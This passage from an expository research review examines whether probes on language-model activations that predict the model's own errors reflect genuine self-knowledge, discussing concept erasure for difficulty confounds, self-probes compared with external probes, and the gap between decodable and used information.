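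The adjustment can also make a genuine signal look weaker. Suppose there are equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and the scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 0.6-point shift then lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to about 0.67, because most comparisons between a failure and a success pair a hard question with an easy one. In the X-ray study, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731 with a linear probe, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 with a multilayer probe.

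He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that erases the feature separately within each class of the label. For a self-monitoring probe, it would remove differences between hard and easy questions separately for right and wrong answers. Hard questions could still score higher overall, but only because more of them are failures. If the activations encoded only difficulty, along a single direction, TC-LEACE would still delete that direction and so remove the false signal.

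With this variant, the linear probe for a collapsed lung still scored 0.865 on the X-rays. Nonlinear leakage remained, since the tube was still detectable at 0.767 among X-rays with the same diagnosis. The variant also needs enough cases of every combination of label and confound. Very few X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the eraser had to estimate one of its directions in 768 dimensions from about 100 images. In a self-monitoring study, wrong answers to easy questions could be just as scarce.

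### Nonlinear erasers and what they cost

Stronger erasers try to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class of the feature. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces one called LEOPARD, which looks for a set of dimensions in which the classes are as hard to tell apart as possible and keeps only those. It compares the classes with a measure that is zero only if their distributions are identical, so it captures differences in spread and shape as well as in averages. In practice the match is approximate and can leave a strong linear signal, so the better version of LEOPARD applies a form of LEACE first.

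Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from BERT activations for about 400,000 short biographies, then trained multilayer classifiers to predict each person's gender and profession from the edited activations. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear erasure methods.

| Eraser | Accuracy for gender (%) | Accuracy for profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
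| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Guessing without the activations | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Every method lowered accuracy for gender to near chance, but also lowered accuracy for profession by 14 to 29 percentage points. On the same kind of data, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy for profession by only 2 points, though LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from recovering gender.

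A newer method removes gender while preserving more information about profession. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress an activation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version and the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the two. After erasure, gender could be predicted with about 56 percent accuracy and profession with about 74 percent. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method they tested, Obliviator, reached 61 percent for profession, even though it used the profession labels in training.

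Simai and colleagues prove that their method erases everything about the feature and keeps everything else, but only if the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is exactly zero. They also assume that the activation's other information is independent of the erased feature. This assumption is false for difficulty and failure, because hard questions produce more errors. Some information about failure is also information about difficulty, so no eraser can remove everything about difficulty while keeping everything about failure.

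Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built for one family of nonlinear functions work poorly against others. They conjecture that no practical method can block all nonlinear readers without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could hold a feature in effectively encrypted form.

A negative result after nonlinear erasure is hard to interpret. If a self-monitoring probe falls to chance after nonlinear erasure of difficulty, the probe may have relied on difficulty, or the eraser may have destroyed a separate signal. Researchers could run the same eraser with shuffled difficulty scores to measure how much accuracy the probe loses when the scores no longer track difficulty.

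### Checks on the edited activations

Whichever method they use, researchers can test how much of the confound is left before they interpret what the probe still predicts:

1. *Refit linear probes for the confound on the edited activations, and test them on new cases.* A score of 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE is guaranteed and therefore uninformative. The probes should also try to predict difficulty bands, since a probe for the difficulty score alone would miss the *d²* in the example above.
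2. *Refit nonlinear probes too, and use more than one kind.* This is essential if the self-monitoring probe is itself nonlinear. A quadratic probe can detect differences in spread, and decision trees can detect the small offsets that regression leaves behind.
3. *Repeat both tests separately among right answers and among wrong answers.* An average over the two groups can hide leakage in one of them. After TC-LEACE, linear probes should be at chance in both groups. After ordinary LEACE, a genuine signal can produce some leakage here, so a score above chance calls for the fifth check.
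4. *After regression, look for gains in accuracy.* If the self-monitoring probe does better than before, researchers should shuffle the activations' numbers among cases, repeat the regression and retrain the probe. A score above chance on shuffled data points to confound leakage. A score at chance doesn't rule it out. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, ordinary shuffling missed the leak, and they found it only by shuffling within each group of the confound.
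5. *Score the self-monitoring probe on pairs of right and wrong answers from the same difficulty band.* If it still ranks them better than chance, differences between bands can't be the reason, even if the edited activations contain difficulty in a form that the other checks missed.

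## Does the remaining signal concern this model or only the question?

The argument's fourth premise is that the remaining signal concerns this model's own state. Even a perfect control for difficulty would not establish this, because a probe could still predict errors from a question's topic, as in the earlier example of a model weak in history.

### Every activation is a function of the input

A language model with fixed weights that always picks its most probable next token gives the same answer whenever it receives the same question *q*. The activation *h* and the correctness of the answer, *Y*, are therefore both functions of *q*, so *H(Y | Q) = 0*. By the data-processing inequality, the activation carries no information that the question lacks, and in that sense no part of it is "about the model".

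Random sampling doesn't change this much. Two attempts at the same question can differ, but each activation is still a function of the question and the tokens written so far. A reader who sees those tokens has the same information, which is why a fine-tuned language model could do about as well as Kirin's probe from the same 48 tokens of reasoning.

Even a label computed from a model's activations can be predictable from the text alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, each with one of two labels. Each label depended on where the model's activation for that description fell along the direction in which activations vary most. The model learned to predict the labels of new descriptions, and earlier researchers took this as evidence of introspection. But linear probes given only the word embeddings, before any layer had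 processed them, predicted the labels at least as well. When the labels instead followed an arbitrary direction unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

Some labels don't depend on the model being probed, so a probe for them measures a property of the question. Seo and colleagues criticise the SelfAware dataset, which tests whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" That question is labelled unanswerable for every model, however much the model knows about mountains.

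### Comparing readers

Since information alone can't settle the matter, researchers compare readers with limited abilities. Own-state information is information in a model's activations about its own processing that outside readers of the same input cannot recover. The usual test trains two kinds of probe to predict the same thing, whether a target model will answer correctly. A self-probe reads the target's activations, and an external probe reads some other encoding of the same question:

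*own advantage = AUROC(self-probe) − AUROC(best external probe)*

Both kinds of probe are trained on the target's record of right and wrong answers, so an external probe can also learn that the target is weak on history questions. But it has no access to the target's processing of the question.

A positive difference shows only that the outside readers in the study failed to recover something. The quality of those readers therefore matters a great deal:

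| Outside reader | Model and task | Self-probe | Outside reader's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length (Di Cicco) | Qwen3-4B, programming | 0.881 | 0.657 |
| Text encoder with 22.7 million parameters (Seo and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, simple facts | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| Text embedding model (Cencerrado and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.804 | 0.852 |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the first gap, though the largest, provides the least evidence about own-state information, because prompt length is such a poor summary of a question.

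Seo and colleagues attribute the gap in the second row, 0.062, to the model's self-awareness. This assumes that the small encoder picks up everything about the question that Llama does, but shares none of Llama's factual knowledge. These assumptions conflict, because recognising some features of a question, such as how obscure a name is, requires knowledge of the world. The small encoder probably misses much of this information, so part of the gap attributed to self-awareness probably reflects information about the question.

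The same problem affects their most striking result. When the test questions came from topics absent from training, the self-probe fell to 0.703 and the encoder to 0.576, so the gap doubled to 0.128. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes rely more on information about the model once topic shortcuts are gone. But the signal could be general information about which names are obscure, as with the trivia probe that transferred to questions about cities, and Llama probably has more of that information than a tiny encoder.

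Using another large language model as the outside reader addresses this, but one model's activations may simply be better than another's for every purpose. Consider two hypothetical models, A and B:

| | AUROC for A's success | AUROC for B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A's activations | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| B's activations | 0.76 | 0.74 |

A's activations predict A's success better than B's activations do, by 0.04 (0.80 versus 0.76). But they also predict B's success better by 0.04 (0.78 versus 0.74), so A's lead reflects activations that are more predictive in general. Own-state information should give each model's activations an extra advantage in predicting that model's own success. Here that extra advantage, the two self-prediction scores minus the two cross-prediction scores, is *(0.80 + 0.74) − (0.78 + 0.76) = 0*.

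### How agreement between models can hide own-state information

Ashuach and colleagues ran the comparison between language models on a larger scale. Their targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and each also served as an outside reader for the other two. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters was another outside reader. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents) and two of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K), with 1,000 to 10,000 questions in each. The probes read the activation at the question's last token in every fifth layer, and the main scores are averages over those layers.

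On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. External probes did as well for every target on maths problems, and about as well for two of the three on factual questions. Gemma's self-probe did better than external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations also tended to be the best at predicting the other models' success, like those of model A above.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions. Suppose Gemma's activations contained a perfect private signal of whether Gemma would be right. A probe could use that signal to predict Llama's success correctly about four times in five, without any information about Llama. An external probe can therefore match a self-probe even if both models have information about their own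 states.

To remove this shortcut, they scored the probes only on disagreement subsets, the questions that either the target or the outside model got right, but not both. On TriviaQA, these subsets contained 1,588 to 2,320 of the 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models. Self-probes now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset, with both linear and multilayer probes.

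The table shows the linear results from a later version of the test, which added the larger Qwen3 32B as both a target and an outside reader. Each number is the self-probe's AUROC minus the AUROC of the best external probe using another language model.

| Target | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
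| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.012 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.005 | 0.016 | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | 0.022 | −0.006 | 0.015 |

With this stronger external probe, the advantage remained significant in seven of the original nine combinations. On the MATH disagreements, every difference was slightly negative, between −0.011 and −0.004. On GSM1K, external probes did better at most layers.

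Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5 percent, but this isn't a gain of 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the external probe's score and a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

*(self − external) / (1 − external)*

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 was 6.8 percent of that distance. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation gives AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 for the self-probes of the three original targets on the factual disagreements. Any own-state information these probes detected is much too weak to predict individual errors.

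### Why the probes were not retrained, and what follows

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions and did not retrain them on the disagreements. Within a disagreement subset, the target model is right exactly when the outside model is wrong. If Llama is the target and Gemma the outside model, a probe trained on Gemma's activations within that subset could predict very accurately when Llama would succeed just by detecting when Gemma was about to fail.

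Keeping the original probes avoids this but creates a bias in the other direction. In the earlier case, Gemma's activations reveal Gemma's success perfectly. If Llama's activations reveal nothing, the external probe still learns from the full training set that Llama tends to succeed when Gemma does. That rule is always wrong on the disagreements, so the external probe's AUROC there is 0, while Llama's self-probe scores 0.5, which is chance. The self-probe therefore has a large advantage even though Llama's activations contain no information about Llama.

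Something like this may have happened on a small scale with Qwen3 32B on TriviaQA, where the reported figures work out to about 0.49 for the self-probe and 0.46 for the external probe. The difference was statistically significant, but the self-probe was no better than chance.

Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the questions on which models disagree are an unusual sample. These questions tend to be near the edge of what models know, and self-probes might do better on them for reasons unrelated to information about the model's own state. They reply that such a shift should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but external probes lost more accuracy. This reply is weak because external probes learned a rule from shared successes that is reversed on the disagreements, so they should lose more anyway.

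The maths results answer the objection better. Ashuach and colleagues built the MATH subsets in the same way, and these contained an even larger share of the questions, yet self-probes had no advantage there. So neither the unusual sample nor the filtering automatically produces an advantage. The reversed rule also hurts an external probe only if the outside model's activations carry information about that model's own success that the target's activations don't. The factual result is therefore fairly good evidence that at least one model of a pair has information about its own state, but less clear evidence about which one does.

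Researchers could avoid both biases by training and testing probes only on questions that Gemma got wrong, to separate those that Llama got right from those it also got wrong. Gemma's result would then be the same for every question, so a signal of Gemma's success would neither raise nor lower the external probe's accuracy. Researchers could also use conditional probing, which tests whether adding Llama's activations to Gemma's improves predictions of Llama's success.

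The factual advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive from about the tenth to fifteenth layer, which fits a process of retrieving facts from memory. Ashuach and colleagues also gave the model only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on the resulting activations kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the three factual datasets, so much of the overall signal comes from which people and things a question mentions.

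### Predictors that use other models' records

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two whole language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to predict whether Llama would answer multiple-choice exam questions correctly, given only the question. Llama's predictions were 77.6 percent accurate, and Qwen's were 78.2 percent accurate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answered about 78 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good predictors.

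When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did. That result mostly reflects subject knowledge, because a model that can answer a question correctly can also check another model's answer to it.

They also trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. With the answers visible, its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained only on that model's record. For Gemma 3 27B, the general predictor scored 0.865 and the specific one 0.811. The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain part of its lead. Even so, other models' records would help little if the models' failures had little in common. The result shows how well an outside predictor can do, but the evaluation used all questions, so it could miss a small private signal for the reason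 Ashuach and colleagues give.

Models' statements about themselves follow the same pattern. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. They then picked one representative model for each of five benchmarks and two for the sixth, and asked each one 20 times per question. The average opinion of all the models predicted the chosen model's success better than its own answers did in six of seven tests, and the seventh was almost a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions, its own answers gave an AUROC of 0.622 and the average opinion gave 0.750.

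An average over many models is less noisy than one model's estimate, so Moran and Whiting also compared models in pairs to see whether the more confident model on a question was also more successful. On factual questions the correlation was only 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. On one maths benchmark it remained, but mainly because models trained to reason were solving the problem before estimating whether they could. These results concern stated confidence, and a model's activations may contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

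### Weaknesses across kinds of task

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, looked for own-state information at the level of task types, such as counting objects or reading charts. Among 27 open models that process images and text, differences between tasks explained 44 percent of the variation in accuracy, and differences between models' overall levels explained 36 percent. The other 20 percent was specific to combinations of model and task, and noise could not explain most of it. Models therefore have individual weaknesses that a probe might find.

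For three of the models, Kim and Moon saved the activation just before the model predicted its own accuracy on a kind of task. They trained linear probes to predict the model's true accuracy from that activation, and tested the probes on kinds of task absent from the training data. To remove the effect of difficulty shared across models, they measured the partial correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's accuracy, controlling for other models' average accuracy.

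On 31 kinds of task, the partial correlations were −0.38, −0.24 and 0.22, and no confidence interval lay entirely above zero. In a second test, which varied image quality and the number of objects to count, the probe for GLM-4.6V-Flash reached 0.44. Probes on the other two models' activations predicted GLM's accuracy nearly as well, at 0.35 and 0.33, so the 0.44 alone would have been misleading evidence of self-knowledge.

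Each probe had only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions to learn from, so the study could easily have missed a modest signal. Kim and Moon did find such a signal once the models started answering. The probability a model gave to its own answers on five questions of each kind had an average partial correlation of 0.26 with its accuracy, while other models' probabilities on the same questions correlated with it at about zero. Own-state information may therefore appear only when a model works on a problem, in which case a probe that reads activations earlier would miss it.

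### Being wrong and being about to refuse

A model's success depends on the world as well as on the model, but the model alone determines whether it refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used the same activations to predict both. It compared each probe with the best of four text-only baselines. The simplest baseline used the words of the question, and the one given the most information also used a rating of the question's expected difficulty.

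Many of the questions were about events after the models' training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B answered 20 percent of these correctly, compared with 47 percent of questions about earlier events. Text features alone identified the later questions with about 95 percent accuracy, so a probe that only detected recent dates would do little better than the baselines. At predicting whether Qwen's answers were correct, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline across all questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions about earlier events. Both differences were within the variation between test sets.

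The probe did much better at telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points. All the refusals were to questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the margin was 9.6 points even among those questions, so the cutoff doesn't explain it. When the probe's direction was translated into words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", and Qwen usually begins its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The paper concludes that the probe detects a commitment to those opening words, not general self-knowledge.

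A correctness probe's advantage over text baselines can vary widely between models. On a dataset of questions about people and things of varying fame, it was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. The paper suggests that training may explain the difference, because Llama 3 was trained on examples of refusing questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Llama's result is a promising case of a probe using information about the model's own state, but the baselines contained little world knowledge and may have missed how obscure the names were. Predicting Llama's success from Qwen's activations would be a stronger test.

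### Private information is not yet self-representation

The evidence gives the fourth premise limited support. For factual questions, where models differ in what they remember, a model's internal state probably contains information specific to that model about whether its answer is correct, but the measured advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues found no such advantage for maths problems. The remaining signal in any particular study could concern the model or only the question, and controlling for prompt length or difficulty can't show which.

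Even a large advantage over every outside reader would not show that the model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues treat privileged access, meaning dependence on internal states beyond what the input reveals, as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Even if that advantage is real, a model could achieve it by simulating what it would normally do and reporting the result, without representing any of its states as such.

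They compare the missing element to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its activations in the ordinary way.

Information can be private to a model without being a higher-order representation. Suppose an actor appeared often in one model's training data and rarely in another's. The first model may produce a richer activation for his name, and a probe could use that richness to predict that the model will answer correctly. An outside reader might be unable to tell how detailed this model's representation of the actor is, so the information would be private. But the activation could still represent only the actor, in more or less detail. For it to be a higher-order representation, something in the model would also have to represent that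 detail as a sign of how reliable its answer is.

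## Present, usable and used: three claims a probe can be taken to support

A signal that is private to one model and predicts better than chance after every control can still have no effect on what that model does next. The argument's fifth premise, that the model uses the signal as information about itself, is therefore a separate claim.

### Three levels

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort claims about representation in brains and machines into three levels:

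- *Information.* An internal state carries information about something if it statistically depends on it. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.
- *Usability.* The information is relevant to the system's goals, and a later process could feasibly read it. These two conditions can come apart. The retina's output contains the identity of the objects in view, but in a format that no simple reader could decode. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a readable format, though texture does not help the rat find food.
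- *Use.* The state has a causal effect on the system's behaviour or on another part of the system, such as its memory.

Baker and colleagues treat linear decoding as typical evidence that information is usable, but stress that it cannot establish that the network uses it. They do not rank the levels, because different projects need different ones. An engineer adapting a trained network to a new task, for example, only needs the network to contain the right information in a readable format.

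Di Cicco's probe still reached an AUROC of 0.842 after prompt length was subtracted, which supports claims about what information is present and what format it is in. Whether that information is also relevant to the model's goals depends on what the model can do with it. Advance notice of failure would help a model that can ask for clarification or run tests, but not one that must write a single program immediately. The study gives no evidence about whether the model uses the information. Better controls would narrow down what the signal is about, but they would not show that the model's behavior depends on it.

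Pohl and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in neuroscience. A neural response can be sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, or functional, meaning the brain uses it downstream. In these terms, a control for difficulty tests whether a signal is invariant to difficulty, and a signal could be invariant without being functional.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often go straight from decoding to representation. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. By "represents" they mean that the activity carries the information and plays a role in the system because it does, so the dictum covers use as well. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

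1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the experimental conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it, since the brain has to decode it too.
3. A state represents something if it reliably carries information about it, in a format suited to that role.
4. Linear classifiers resemble the brain's own decoding closely enough to stand in for it.
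5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode something, the brain probably represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues regard the first two steps as fairly uncontroversial. The second cannot support the conclusion alone, because it infers decodability from representation, while the dictum infers representation from decodability. They object mainly to the fourth step, because a linear classifier may resemble the brain's decoding in form and still rely on different information.

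Their best example comes from the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists have a good understanding of how neurons encode the orientation of lines. Neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns about 2 millimetres across in humans, and each measurement in a typical brain scan averages over a wider block than that. Decoders can still identify orientation from such scans. Researchers have variously attributed this to uneven sampling of the columns, to biases in how the region maps the visual field, and to activity caused by the edges of the image. So even when the brain represents the feature a decoder identifies, the decoder may be relying on a different signal.

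Decoding a signal may be only weak evidence that a model uses it. Suppose linear probes can decode 95 percent of the signals that a model uses and 80 percent of comparable signals that it ignores. Successful decoding then multiplies the odds of use by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a probability of 50 percent to only 54 percent. A failure to decode would lower the same 50 percent to 20 percent. These rates are invented, but successful decoding is weak evidence of use whenever probes are good at finding unused signals.

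Some neuroscientists strengthen the inference by linking decoding to behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects, and researchers could decode the shape category from both early visual cortex and a later area, the lateral occipital complex. Decoding matched performance only in the later area, where it succeeded on trials that people got right and failed on trials they got wrong. This suggests that their judgments depended on that area. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this insufficient, because an area may carry information that merely accompanies the information the brain uses. They prefer studies that use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. In two such studies, people categorised objects faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's decision boundary.

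A comparable test for a self-monitoring probe would be whether its score predicts how strongly the model hedges or how often it rechecks its work. Predicting errors would not count, because researchers trained the probe to do that.

The case for decoding is stronger in artificial networks than in brains, because researchers can track how a signal develops from layer to layer. If a linear probe is near chance in early layers and accurate in the middle ones, the layers between have put the information into a format the probe can read. It would be odd for training to produce that change if nothing depended on it. Baker and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a system uses information that is present, relevant and easy to decode, but note that this assumption sometimes fails.

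### Encoding what the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their training task requires. They trained small sentence-reading networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had decoded grammatical properties such as tense from networks of this kind.

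Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 in all, so that tense could not help it distinguish one answer from another. They trained a second network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then trained the same kind of probe on each network to tell past from present. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and again for its object. The table gives probe accuracy for one of their four network designs, with chance at 50 percent.

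| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs (%) | Trained where the property never varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points across the four designs and three properties. Memorising words cannot explain this, because the words that carried each property in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

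Much of the signal came from an earlier stage of training. The networks started with word vectors already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues repeated the design on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 percent with those vectors to 61.4 percent with random ones. A signal in a chat model could likewise come from its original training to predict text, and may not contribute to the answers the model now gives.

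Accuracy remained above chance even with random vectors, so Ravichander and colleagues looked for incidental encoding in a simpler setting. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Detection was less accurate in networks with fewer hidden units, while task accuracy stayed about the same. Networks with spare capacity seem to keep information they do not need, and current language models have far more capacity than these networks did.

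The experiments refute the general rule that a network uses whatever a probe can decode. They are weaker evidence about any particular signal in a current language model. Such a model learns to predict all kinds of text, so almost any property of text is of some use to it. Researchers could also hardly build a training set in which the model's own errors never varied.

### A model that always answers yes

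*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model does. The 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B was given a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 trials, while in the rest a single change of meaning had made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

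A linear probe on the 18th layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data. AUROC was 0.60 or below through the fourth layer and reached about 0.95 by the 16th. A baseline that measured word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.759. The probe still reached 0.897 when the invalid conclusions used essentially the same words as the valid ones.

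Villuri and colleagues then traced how far the information travelled. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two of these scores is a margin:

*m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)*

If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. Without a probe or any training, this margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But it was positive in every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the answer was always YES. Most of the information was present in the output scores, but the answers didn't reflect it because the threshold was badly placed.

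When a model's answers reveal nothing, comparing the probe with the margin distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Probe | Margin | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Only access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing a linear reader could recover |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 82 percent. The examples moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and largely preserved the ranking of trials by margin.

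The probe beat the margin by 0.076, so a small part of the information was concealed. This gap shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion version. The small model also answered YES throughout a second task, which was to check where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With four to six moves, the probe scored only 0.581 and the margin 0.538, so there was little information to detect.

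Information can also reach the output and have the wrong effect. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the letters B and A, the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter version's margin fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. The margin ranked almost every invalid conclusion above the valid ones, so no choice of threshold could correct the error. Baker and colleagues call such cases misuse, and compare them to a person in prism glasses who sees an object clearly but reaches to one side of it.

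It is debatable whether the small model used the information about validity, because its output scores varied with validity but its answers did not. Villuri and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so the signal in the 18th layer may not have caused the scores to vary.

The always-YES model, Qwen, also shows how easily a probe can be mistaken for a self-monitoring probe. Because Qwen always answered YES, it was wrong exactly when the conclusion was invalid, so the labels "invalid conclusion" and "this model is about to be wrong" were identical. The same probe could therefore be presented as predicting the model's own errors with an AUROC of 0.964. But detecting whether the conclusion was valid is enough to explain that score. When Villuri and colleagues probed the activations of a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, on the same trials, they got 0.990, so a probe on another model's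 activations could predict Qwen's errors at least as well as a probe on Qwen's own.

The case for probing activations was much weaker when models wrote their conclusions freely. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness for the 4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, while probes on its activations reached 0.818. This is because the models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the answer alone. When correctness was predicted before the answer began, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new kinds of problem. The activations may still contain extra information, but showing this requires these comparisons. All the tasks were synthetic and no model had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results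 may differ for other tasks or larger models.

### Use as information about oneself

Even if researchers showed that a signal changes a model's answers, they would still have to find out what the model uses it as, because a signal that represents only the problem's difficulty could have the same effect.

Baker and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in frogs. The optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey. Neuroscientists have known for decades that this activity causes the strike, but they still disagree about whether it represents food or just small moving objects, so knowing that a state causes a behaviour does not settle what the state represents.

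The two readings of a self-monitoring signal make different predictions when a question's difficulty doesn't match the model's reliability on it. A model may have learned some obscure facts well and retrieve some easy ones badly. If the signal makes the model hedge on obscure questions it can answer, it is probably tracking obscurity. If the model instead hedges where it fails to retrieve the fact, the signal is a better candidate for information about the model itself.

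Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tried to test self-monitoring directly by asking models to report their own activations. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it. The reporting task had four steps:

1. Choose a direction in the model's activation space at one layer.
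2. Run the model on a sentence describing a moral or immoral action, average its activations over the sentence, and measure how far the average lies along that direction.
3. Label the sentence 1 if this value is above the median and 0 otherwise.
4. Show the model a series of sentences with their labels, then a new sentence, and have it predict the label.

The prompt described the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain". Llama 3.1 8B predicted the label better as it saw more examples. It did best on the direction that a logistic regression had found for separating moral from immoral sentences. It did worse on directions with a less clear meaning, and worst on those along which activations varied least. An ideal observer with access to the activations did much better than the model on every direction. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their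 own activity, and they call this part a metacognitive space.

A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. If the labels roughly separate moral from immoral sentences, the model can predict them from the text alone, as in any other classification task. This also explains why the model does best on the direction with the clearest meaning.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral and immoral labels among the sentences before training the logistic regression. The regression then found an arbitrary direction, and they labelled new sentences by the model's activations along it, as before. These labels described the model's internal state as accurately as the original ones, but the model could no longer infer them from a sentence's moral content. With these labels, both Llama 3.1 8B and the 70-billion-parameter version did little better than always guessing the same label.

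The arbitrary direction makes the gap between usability and use unusually clear. The researchers defined the labels by a linear readout of the activations, so the information was present and a linear reader could recover it perfectly, but the models still could not report it.

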